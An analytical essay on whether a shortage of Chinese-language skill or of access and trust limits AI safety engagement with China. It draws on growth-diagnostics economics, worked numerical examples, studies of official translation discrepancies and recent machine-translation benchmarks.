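# Is Language Skill or Access and Trust the Binding Constraint on AI Safety Engagement with China?

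## What AI safety engagement with China consists of

AI safety engagement with China is contact between Chinese and foreign governments, experts and companies that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Those risks include attacks on computer networks, help with making biological weapons, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. The work consists of official and private meetings, and of research that explains Chinese laws, speeches and technical papers to people who cannot read them.

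People who want more AI safety engagement with China disagree about what holds it back. Some think too few people outside China can read the Chinese material, while others think too few are people whom Chinese officials and experts will meet and trust. A foundation that can pay only one salary has to take a view, because translators seldom also convene private meetings.

### Official and unofficial talks

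Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks. In Track 1, governments talk to each other and can make commitments. In Track 1.5, as the United States Institute of Peace defines it, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 has no government participants. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives as an example of Track 1.5 a China-US dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think tank experts, retired officials, and serving officials and officers.

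There is little official dialogue with China on AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, and by November Brookings had held a public event on the formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Britain also has a formal dialogue with China, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* described as a possible window on the West while the American talks stalled.

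Unofficial talks are more numerous. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites a count of twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Participants can speak without defending their government's position, and governments can use them to try out an idea cheaply. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave an instance in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). After China cut off military talks in 2022, her side floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the level and topics at which those talks might resume, and then negotiated the resumption through formal channels. (Her story also shows how loosely people use the labels, since a serving official was behind the ideas.)

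It is hard to tell how much credit such meetings deserve. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that years of quiet Track 2 dialogue made this possible. Concordia AI credits the official Geneva meeting, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that this meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress. Shanahan's account is plausible, but he is assessing talks he took part in, and we cannot test whether the leaders would have reached the agreement without them.

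Scientists have their own Track 2 series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first session in England in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. A prize essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), lists later sessions in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Beijing session of March 2024 produced a joint statement of "red lines", including AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. The scientists spent the second day presenting the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

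### Desk work

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese AI policy comes from a few translation projects. One is ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Its issue 343, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, presented the main points of a report by a Chinese state research academy. DigiChina, at Stanford, translates plans and regulations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds commentary to its translations. For CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University explained that the four translated documents followed a pattern common among experts close to the Chinese state, who study the technology, diagnose its gains and risks, and then prescribe what regulators should do. Readers could not tell from the English text alone that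 this pattern was routine.

One translation can serve many later users. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, collects statements by Chinese leaders and scholars. Its first footnote leads to DigiChina's translation of China's 2017 AI plan. The work also does not need a large staff. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists four numbered briefs between 10 September and 29 October 2026, each by one or both of the same two writers.

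### Who takes part

The Western participants are government departments, think tanks, universities, AI companies and non-profits that work on AI safety. The Chinese participants also include ministries, companies and universities, but Chinese think tanks are closer to the state. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the British careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that most of them have some government affiliation and therefore a more direct route to policy than their counterparts in Washington or London. China Focus observes that this closeness also makes some Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion.

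Four bodies come up repeatedly in the dispute:

- The Brookings Institution is a Washington think tank that has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University since 2019.
- Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the Chinese partner in that dialogue; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads it.
- Concordia AI is an independent organisation in Beijing that explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners in English, hosts international forums in China, and so acts as an intermediary.
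- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025, that DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes as China's apparent equivalent of the national AI safety institutes elsewhere.

### From a document or a meeting to a decision

Information from a Chinese regulation or a frank conversation in Beijing has to go through several steps before it changes what any government or company does. The steps below are only loosely in order, since a ministry can act on a good translation without meeting anyone.

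| Step | What has to happen | Which shortage would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Someone notices that a document or institution exists | Language skill; access, if the material is not public |
| Reading | Someone renders the text accurately | Language skill |
| Interpreting | Someone works out what the terms mean and what weight the text carries | Language skill, with knowledge of Chinese institutions; access to the writers helps |
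| Meeting | The relevant people on both sides talk | Access |
| Being believed | Each side takes the other's words as sincere | Trust, credibility, standing |
| Agreeing | Officials settle on terms and commit to them | Trust; language skill, if the sides use a term differently; leaders' willingness |
| Carrying out | Agencies and companies do what the agreement requires | Trust; also staff and authority inside agencies |

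The evidence for a blockage at the first step is mostly anecdotal. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that when he began his research at Oxford, he came across many Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested. The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 travel report, *Nathan Goes to China*, contrasts a large Chinese technology company, which has a software agent read American debate on AI safety every day, with the American press, which did not cover the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university. This is a real difference in attention, but it is unclear from the anecdote whether the cause is a shortage of people who read Chinese or a shortage of interest.

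The same doubt applies to reading. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that foreign commentators fail to engage with the content of China's AI regulations, because many think the rules are meaningless when the Communist Party can disregard them. Translating the rules will not persuade those commentators. An analyst who can show how officials apply the rules might, but that requires knowledge of Chinese government as much as of the Chinese language.

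Interpretation causes problems even in negotiations. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats, whereas an American would think of protecting users. (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which is why the title of Ding's translation has a slash.) An agreement whose terms the two sides define differently would mean little, even if the people who drafted it had a good relationship.

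Holding a meeting does not guarantee that the right people attend. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American side brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Establishing trust is even harder. Beran told KPBS that AI is among the most difficult topics between the two countries because each fears that the other will use it as a weapon. An opinion column carried by Jewish World Review in September 2026 described the task as persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back.

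Language skill and friendship may not help much at the last step. Kimmel recalls that when the US defence secretary tried to use the crisis telephone line between the two militaries during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine US agencies with some part in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy with China about risk. It describes a similar problem in Beijing.

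Unofficial talks also need what USIP calls "transfer," in which participants pass what they learned to officials through briefings, memos or articles. Brookings and Tsinghua have written a joint glossary of AI terms, which took both language skill and access. But China Focus finds no mechanism that feeds the glossary's definitions into the work of the US standards agency.

### The two claims

The argument for language skill is that much of what Western officials need to know about AI in China is already published, in regulations, plans, standards and scientific papers, but in Chinese, which few outsiders read well. Governments therefore rely on a few translations and on one another's assumptions, and they get basic matters wrong, including whether China cares about AI risk at all. Misinformed negotiators then ask for the wrong things. More people who can read the sources could correct these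 errors without needing anyone's permission.

Ding is the person most closely associated with the premise. 80,000 Hours cites his observation that Chinese translators quickly translate AI news from Western outlets while little is translated the other way, and it considers a shared understanding of AI's risks an important precursor to any agreement. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described the kind of misunderstanding at issue: after ChatGPT appeared, influential people argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. The bluntest statement of a language shortage concerns a different field. Lowy Institute's *Lost in translation* argues that Australian intelligence lacks Mandarin expertise and that AI tools make this shortage more harmful instead of filling it. An intelligence service has to sift far more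 material than a researcher who follows AI regulation, so the argument applies only partly to AI safety.

Advocates of access and trust can accept nearly all of this and still object. They can argue that the important documents eventually get translated, but that no document shows which passages its writers would defend, what they would trade away, or whether they will believe a foreign proposal. People learn these things from counterparts they have known for years, and nobody can form such relationships in the month when a crisis makes them necessary.

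RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) comes close to this position. It argues that later cooperation might depend on engaging Chinese experts now, to build relationships, knowledge of counterparts and "some degree of trust". Its precedent is the US sharing of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND holds that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of such contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan. This evidence covers only three countries, and RAND says only that engagement may matter "if the same principles hold for AI". On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, argued in April 2025 for building trust between the two countries to address existential risks from AI, according to MIRI.

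None of these people or organizations states either claim in its pure form. Ding does not say that translation is the only thing lacking, and RAND does not say that more analysts who read Chinese would be useless. The 80,000 Hours guide recommends translation work and also gives strong networking its own heading among the traits a candidate needs. Actual opinions fall between these extremes, which are worth stating because a hiring decision pushes an employer toward one or the other.

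### Three outcomes that the dispute runs together

Part of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies what it wants more of. One possible goal is better Western understanding of China. Desk research aims at this directly, but so do meetings. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such understanding is useful even if no agreement follows, because a government that knows what Chinese regulators require of their companies can plan its own rules better. Fluency does not make this understanding easy to gain, and *China x AI reference list* (2025) cautions that a deep grasp of the field is very hard to reach even for people who read Chinese and have lived in China.

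Influencing Chinese policy is a different aim, and Ding's asymmetry suggests that language skill matters less for it. If Chinese readers already get Western writing on AI quickly and in their own language, a lack of English speakers who know Chinese is unlikely to be what stops Western arguments from persuading them. Suspicion of the source is a more likely obstacle. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views Concordia AI summarised in May 2026, wants exchanges on incident reporting and on methods of testing models, but says that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone. Influence may be difficult even for organisations inside China. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that CnAISDA, whose members include leading Chinese experts, faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

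Agreements between governments need officials on both sides who want them, and experts with different experience disagree about how likely talks are to be productive. Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue on AI safety. One group had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was taking part in current Track 2 talks. Both thought cooperation on the topics valuable. The veterans of official talks gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 participants were more hopeful about nearly all the topics. Kimmel does not say how many people he asked, so the difference is only suggestive, but both groups had already had access to Chinese counterparts and still disagreed about what that access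 could achieve.

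## What it means for a constraint to bind

If both language skill and access are in short supply, an employer or a foundation has to ask which shortage matters most.

A shortage is a binding constraint if relieving it would improve the outcome most, while relieving other shortages would do little or nothing. Something can therefore be very scarce without being a binding constraint. Suppose only five people outside China could read a certain Chinese technical standard. If no negotiator or company would act differently after seeing a translation, a sixth reader would not change the outcome.

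Economists express this idea with a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of a scarce input would improve the result. OPM's *Why do we need diagnostics?* describes the last step of a diagnosis as estimating the shadow price of each constraint and comparing them. If a result Y = f(R, A) depends on reading capacity R and access A, the shadow price of reading capacity is f(R + 1, A) − f(R, A), and the shadow price of access is f(R, A + 1) − f(R, A). An input can have a shadow price even if nobody sells it. For example, a frank conversation with a Chinese regulator has value if it changes what someone decides.

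### Growth diagnostics

The idea is best known from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) tried to explain why some countries had grown slowly despite impressive market reforms. They argued that a government has limited political capital and wastes it by working through a long list of reforms, many of which address obstacles that are not holding growth back.

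Their formal argument starts from an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or missing markets, each of which opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who undertake it. The effect on welfare u of a small change in distortion τⱼ is

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

where λⱼ is the shadow price of distortion j, and μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the social and private values of activity i. The first term is the direct gain from reducing the distortion. The second term covers side effects on other distorted activities, and these can be harmful. If a country protects both steel and cars with tariffs, for example, cutting only the steel tariff makes car production more profitable when the country already makes too many cars. Since nobody can list all the distortions or predict all the side effects, Hausmann and colleagues recommend starting where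 λ is largest, because side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain.

Side effects of this kind could occur in engagement with China too. An analyst who publishes unflattering translations adds to what outsiders know, but may also cost her employer its invitations to Beijing. (They can also be helpful, if her Chinese makes her a more welcome guest.)

The largest distortion does not necessarily have the largest shadow price. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. Abolishing the tax would do little for growth, because the country has hardly any aircraft industry.

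Hausmann and colleagues applied the method to Brazil and El Salvador, where workers had few years of schooling by Latin American standards. In Brazil, the extra pay that came with schooling was about the highest in the region, while in El Salvador it was below the regional average, so employers were evidently competing for educated workers only in Brazil. The researchers concluded that a lack of education might be part of the reason for slow growth in Brazil but was not a principal reason in El Salvador, where more education would mainly have reduced the extra pay it brought.

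A shortage of savings, the other popular explanation, did not fit El Salvador either. Interest rates there were low, and banks had more money than domestic borrowers wanted. This is a useful warning for the debate about China, because language skill, access and trust can all be scarce while something else limits engagement.

### The four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) wrote a guide to the approach, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, which they called a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about the problem rather than giving step-by-step instructions. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, summarises the approach's four tests. A constraint probably binds if its shadow price is high, if results change when it loosens or tightens, if people try to get around it, and if those who depend least on the constrained resource do best. The reasoning is Bayesian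 in that analysts estimate how likely a constraint is to bind and revise the estimate as evidence appears, though they seldom calculate the probabilities. Surveys, prices and even anecdotes can count as evidence if they fit a coherent causal story.

One sign that a constraint binds is a high shadow price, meaning that people would give up a lot to relax it. If analysts who read Chinese earn much more than equally experienced analysts who do not, or if their posts stay vacant for months, employers are probably short of people with the language skill. Access has no salary attached, so the evidence is what people give up to get it. They may wait half a year for an invitation, send their most senior staff on long trips, or drop a sensitive topic from the agenda so that a meeting isn't cancelled.

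Pay is a weaker signal here than in Brazil, because non-profit employers can offer only what their funders provide. Low salaries and few vacancies might mean that nobody needs more analysts, or that funders have not thought of paying for them. Lippolis reports a related criticism by the economists Aghion and Durlauf, that growth diagnostics cannot deal with cases where an input lacks both supply and demand. This could happen if few people train as Chinese-language analysts because there are few jobs, and employers create few jobs because they know of no candidates.

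If a constraint binds, easing it should improve results. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani compare Ghana with Thailand. Schooling expanded greatly in Ghana after 1970, but income per person stagnated, while Thailand's income boomed with a smaller expansion in schooling. A lack of schooling therefore seems unlikely to have been the main constraint on Ghana's growth.

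The equivalent for language skill would be a sudden improvement in translation, from better software or a new translation project. One could then check whether officials and journalists made fewer mistakes about Chinese policy. For access, one could look at what happened after governments lifted a travel restriction or resumed official talks. This evidence is harder to interpret because leaders who reopen talks are usually also more willing to agree. If an agreement follows, we cannot tell whether the meetings or the new willingness produced it. Translation software improves regardless of relations between Washington and Beijing, so it provides a cleaner experiment.

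An organisation without staff who read Chinese might try to get around that constraint by using machine translation, getting help from a bilingual student, or relying on English briefs from an intermediary such as Concordia AI. One without access might work through the same intermediary, meet Chinese scientists at conferences in third countries, or ask a retired official to pass on a message.

A workaround is an ambiguous sign that a constraint binds. People go to the trouble of finding one only if the shortage hurts them, but a workaround that is cheap and good enough also removes most of the harm. A think tank that machine-translates every new Chinese regulation has felt a shortage of people who can read Chinese, but it may no longer have much use for another. Workarounds indicate a binding constraint when they stay expensive or work badly.

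One sign that an input is the binding constraint is that those who need the least of it succeed. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's illustration that, among the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and very few are hippopotamuses, which suggests that a lack of water keeps other animals out. The same test can be applied to this field by comparing how much language skill and access each kind of work requires. Private dialogues that use interpreters need a lot of access and only a little reading. If they flourished while close study of Chinese technical standards was rare, language skill would look like the constraint. If newsletters flourished while frank exchanges between companies were lacking, that would point to access.

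The number of dialogues does not measure their success, since a dialogue can meet every year without influencing anyone. The twelve unofficial dialogues that Kimmel mentions outnumber the handful of translation projects, but that does not establish that language skill is what the field lacks.

Rodrik used the camels to question asking successful firms about their main problems, since those firms succeeded partly by coping with the worst one. The same caution applies to interviews with veteran participants in dialogues, who have already gained access. Hahn doubts this, because a camel living in a desert would surely still worry about water. He suggests separating the constraints on existing firms from those that prevent new firms from appearing. Established dialogues might likewise be short of people who read Chinese well, while newcomers cannot get a first meeting.

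### A worked example

A numerical example shows how much depends on whether one input can substitute for the other. Suppose an organisation has four analysts who read Chinese (reading capacity, R = 4) and two working relationships with Chinese institutions (access, A = 2). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real organisation.

In the first case, every useful piece of work requires one unit of each input, so output is min(R, A), the smaller of the two numbers. With two relationships and four analysts, the organisation produces 2, and two of the analysts add nothing to output. A fifth analyst would also add nothing, but a third relationship would raise output to 3.

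In the second case the inputs can partly replace each other, and output is R^0.3 × A^0.7. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input grows by 1%, so this formula gives access more influence. Output starts at 2.46. Another analyst adds about 0.17, or 7%, and another unit of access adds about 0.81, or 33%.

A third case uses the same staff and contacts with the exponents exchanged, so that reading is the more influential input.

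| Formula | Output at R = 4, A = 2 | Gain from one more reader | Gain from one more unit of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(R, A) | 2 | 0 | 1 (50%) |
| R^0.3 × A^0.7 | 2.46 | 0.17 (7%) | 0.81 (33%) |
| R^0.7 × A^0.3 | 3.25 | 0.55 (17%) | 0.42 (13%) |

Only the first formula makes "binding" all-or-nothing. Under the other two, both inputs always have some value, so binding is a matter of degree. One input can still be hard to replace with the other. Under the second formula, an organisation with four analysts and two relationships would need about twenty analysts to maintain its output if it lost one relationship.

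The formula that fits best probably depends on the work. Drafting a joint text with a Chinese institution is close to the first, since it cannot start without a partner and will go wrong if nobody checks the Chinese version. Tracking Chinese regulation is closer to the third, because published documents contain many of the answers one would otherwise seek in a meeting.

### The scarcest input and the best purchase

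The organisation in the example has fewer units of access than units of reading capacity under all three formulas, but under the third it gains more from another reader than from another unit of access. The scarcest input is therefore not always the most useful one to add, even when both cost the same.

A unit of access and another analyst are unlikely to cost the same. Under the second formula, a unit of access adds about 4.7 times as much as the next analyst. If it costs more than about 4.7 times as much, the analyst adds more per dollar, so a foundation that accepts every argument for the importance of access could still be right to hire one. But each further analyst adds less than the one before, so it would take about 6.3 more analysts to match one unit of access. A foundation choosing between a unit of access and spending the same money on analysts should therefore prefer access until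 it costs more than about 6.3 times as much as an analyst. Under the first formula, hiring another analyst is not justified at any price.

The binding constraint also differs between organisations. Suppose a dialogue organiser has four good relationships but only one analyst who reads Chinese. Under the second formula, which favours access, a second analyst would raise its output by 23% and a fifth relationship by only 17%. Two organisations can therefore disagree about what the field needs because each is correctly describing its own shortage.

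The right purchase can likewise depend on the outcome an organisation wants. The third formula might describe its attempts to understand Chinese policy, and the second might describe its attempts to influence that policy.

Relieving one constraint can also make another bind. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis interrupted growth in 2002. Weak institutions had mattered less when the economy was stagnant, but their shadow price rose as it grew. In the example with fixed proportions, two more relationships would bring the organisation to four units of each input. Adding only a fifth relationship or only a fifth analyst would then have no effect, but adding both would raise output from 4 to 5.

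That last result supports an objection Lippolis attributes to the economist Rodriguez, who asked why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. Lippolis adds that in their reports on individual countries, the originators of growth diagnostics often recommend working on several constraints. An employer might do the equivalent by hiring one analyst and paying for her to spend part of each year in Beijing.

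An input missing from the formula can matter more than either of these. If useful work also requires trust T, and output is min(R, A, T) with T = 1, the organisation produces 1. More analysts would not increase output, and more meetings would do so only if they built trust.

Santos and Hani distinguish between a country that has too few skilled people and one where employers cannot reach the skilled people it has, for instance because of licensing rules or because young graduates wait for government jobs. A shortage of people who read Chinese can also be of either kind. Many people outside China read Chinese well. If they work in banking or literature, an AI safety organisation might do better to advertise among them and teach them about AI than to pay for more language courses.

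### Whether access and trust can be measured

One might object that the formulas give guesses a false precision, because access and trust do not come in units. A relationship with a Chinese computer scientist is no substitute for one with an official at the foreign ministry, and two acquaintances in the same ministry may be worth little more than one. Relationships also belong to people more than to organisations, so an employer can lose them when someone resigns. Trust is even harder to quantify, since a single leaked remark might destroy what took ten years to build.

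The objection is right about the numbers, but language skill is hardly easier to count. Economists long measured education in years of schooling, then found that this often did not measure learning. Santos and Hani cite research showing that in six of the ten developing countries studied, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Degrees in Chinese may be an equally poor guide to who can interpret a ministry's draft rules.

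A funder also does not need exact shadow prices, because it only has to rank its options. *Growth Diagnostics for a Resource-Rich Transition Economy*, a paper on Mongolia, presents the method as useful when missing data prevent economists from estimating shadow prices. The closer the options are, the more accurate the comparison must be. If a unit of access costs the same as a reader and seems to add 4.7 times as much, access would still rank first even if that estimate were four times too high. If access costs four times as much, an estimate a fifth too high would reverse the ranking.

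Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure they have found the right constraint, but he values the method because it makes people state their assumptions. Anyone who recommends a policy must presume that a particular constraint binds, and can be asked for the evidence. In this dispute, advocates of more analysts should be able to name a decision that went wrong because nobody had read an available document, and advocates of dialogues should be able to name one that a conversation corrected or would have corrected.

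Examples alone may not show which constraint binds. Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom produces priorities in practice, because almost any problem turns out to be a major constraint in some context. Both sides of this debate have such examples, including the ambiguity of "secure and controllable" and the mismatched delegations in Geneva. Each example identifies something that was missing, but ranking the two shortages would require finding cases in which an organisation gained either language skill or access and trust, but not both, and checking whether anyone decided differently.

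## What Chinese-language skill supplies, and how much of it machines now do

The formulas above treat reading capacity as one number, but an employer who advertises for Chinese-language skill may want any of four abilities: finding a relevant Chinese source, translating it, judging what it means and how much authority it has within the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs), and speaking in a meeting. Few people have all four. A good translator may not know which of two ministries will enforce a rule, and someone who chats easily in Mandarin may never have read a technical standard. Most of the published evidence about software concerns translation, so employers in 2026 may lack only some of these abilities.

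### Finding a source

Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, began at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then a new group at Oxford that was recruiting interns and listed Chinese as a preferred skill. Ding recalls in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that, while writing a report there, he came across an openly available 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the state research academy CAICT. He translated sections and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails became the newsletter.

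He later found an article about using computer vision to inspect knives on a production line. He also found a survey of thousands of Chinese adults in which a very large majority opposed the sharing of facial data. A Westerner who assumes that Chinese people don't mind surveillance would be unlikely to search for one.

A language model can now search in Chinese and summarise the results in English, which should make relevant material easier to find. The translation tests described below do not cover this ability, because the testers give the model the text. A search also depends on the user's idea of what might exist.

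### Who reads whom

Ding claims that Western writing on AI reaches Chinese readers far more than Chinese writing reaches Western ones. Michael Chui, who interviewed him for McKinsey, said the same is true among specialists. According to Chui, many Chinese AI developers read and even co-author English papers, while very few Western practitioners can keep up with what appears in Chinese, although much of it is public.

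Several translation projects try to correct this. Each week, Ding translates an article, white paper or blog post he enjoyed for ChinAI, which is why it has covered knives. DigiChina translates official texts, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, translates Chinese documents on technology and security. It is hard to tell how much these projects have narrowed the gap, because the number of translations doesn't show who read them.

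The evidence about the Chinese side is better. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years. "AI 2027" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" each had more than twenty sources, "Situational Awareness" had 13, and "Superintelligence Strategy" had six. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, estimates that over a million people read about each of the first two essays and hundreds of thousands about each of the others. He classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content.

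These figures support half of Ding's claim but do not measure the asymmetry, since Duff did not count Western readers of Chinese essays. The readership totals are estimates, and four famous essays with dramatic predictions may not be typical of Western work on AI safety. The readers were mainly the audience of technology and financial media. One state-owned outlet covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third, but Duff found no other state-affiliated coverage. He suggests that technology commentators may influence policymakers, and cites research on how Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign debates into regulation, but he gives no example of these essays influencing policymakers or regulation.

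Chinese readers also received altered versions. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, ranging from 60% for "AI 2027" to 18% for Amodei's essay. A financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and a headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made these cuts, since the originals are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the passages about China. A Chinese expert who knows Amodei only through such a translation may arrive at a meeting with a mistaken idea of his view of the Chinese government.

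### Official English and the Chinese original

English readers of Chinese statements have a similar problem, even though the Chinese government publishes its own English versions of most of its foreign policy statements. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, calls these versions "never right" and has urged colleagues to go back to the Chinese, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Never right’* (2025). The complaint came up again after a telephone call in which China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used the idiom *hao zi wei zhi*. Beijing rendered it as "act accordingly", according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, but in Chinese it can be a warning to behave oneself.

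Mokry (2022), in *What is Lost in Translation?*, examined such differences systematically, and she later summarised her findings in a commentary, *What’s Lost in Translation?*. She took 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents issued between 2013 and 2019, selected the passages on China's view of the world, its foreign policy goals and its means, and compared them with the official English. She sorted the discrepancies into three types:

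- Minor differences do not alter the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world".
- Differences in degree convey the same idea more strongly or weakly, as when "push forward the establishment of" a community becomes "build" one.
- Substantive differences alter the meaning. In one policy paper the United Nations is at the core of the "current" system of global governance, and the English omits "current", which had hinted that the system might change.

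More than half of the documents differed in some way between the Chinese and English versions, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree altered the intentions China signalled. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambitions at odds with existing international norms. In the Chinese version of the 2017 party congress report, for example, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while in the English version it has only encouraged that system's evolution.

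Deciding what conflicts with international norms takes judgement, and another researcher might have counted differently. Mokry studied only foreign policy, so the rates may not hold for AI rules and standards. But she found differences in all the party congress reports, which are the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system, so readers cannot assume that important texts are translated most faithfully.

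It is harder to establish whether the differences are deliberate. Bell (2022) warns in *'Translators and traitors'* that foreign ministry translations vary in quality and are often based on edited paraphrases of what someone said. Mokry cites a ministry translator who describes a much stricter process, in which colleagues weigh every word repeatedly. Both accounts could be right, because a spokesperson's answer to a journalist gets less preparation than a congress report. Bell also observes that the two versions sometimes differ because they address different readers, and careful translators could produce such differences on purpose.

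Mokry then tested whether software could reveal the discrepancies by running the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and comparing the results with the official English. Both tools showed every difference in degree. Google Translate showed 94.7% of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4%, which would fit a total of 38, with Google Translate missing two and DeepL one. The difference that both missed was in a 2019 paper, where the Chinese describes China as a great power that had suffered humiliation and the official English says only "a country".

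The test slightly favoured the software, since Mokry already knew where the differences were. Someone without Chinese would have to compare the two English versions and notice that a verb had changed. Still, this is an easy workaround that anyone could have used in 2022, and it weakens the argument that organisations need more people who read Chinese to catch official mistranslations.

### What tests of machine translation measure

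Translation software has improved so much since then that researchers have trouble measuring its quality. *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report by the AI company Cohere, describes a well-known test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and warns that older automatic scores no longer track human judgement well. In *HardMTBench* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues gave 22 systems a general Chinese-to-English test, and all scored between 87 and 95 out of 100.

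Li and colleagues, who work at Tencent, therefore built a harder test from 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English passages in twelve fields, including law, military affairs and news but not politics. On legal texts, the 22 systems averaged about 92 for overall quality but produced the expected translation of only about 59% of the terms. They did so for 56% of terms in news and 54% in military texts. This measure is strict because it counts an acceptable synonym as a miss, and the averages include small, weak systems. Terminology still matters in policy work, because a reader may take two English renderings of one Chinese term for two different concepts.

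*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper by Tencent's translation team, gives scores for newer models. The team collected 5,000 real-world texts, 500 of them political, and had two AI models look for errors in each translation and score it out of 100. The team also tested the models on the hard Chinese-English passages from the earlier test, with the same judges. The large general models in the table below used a slower mode in which they reason before answering.

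| System | Political texts | Hard Chinese-English texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Hy-MT3 (largest version) | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | not tested | 71.1 |

The order of the top models means little, because one of the two judges was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also came first on political texts, and AI judges are known to favour their own output. Professional annotators are not a reliable standard either. When ten of them scored the same Chinese-English translations, the standard deviation for a typical translation was almost 16 points. But the gap between the leading models and Microsoft's product is too large for these problems to explain, so an organisation that judges machine translation by an older tool is probably underrating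 it.

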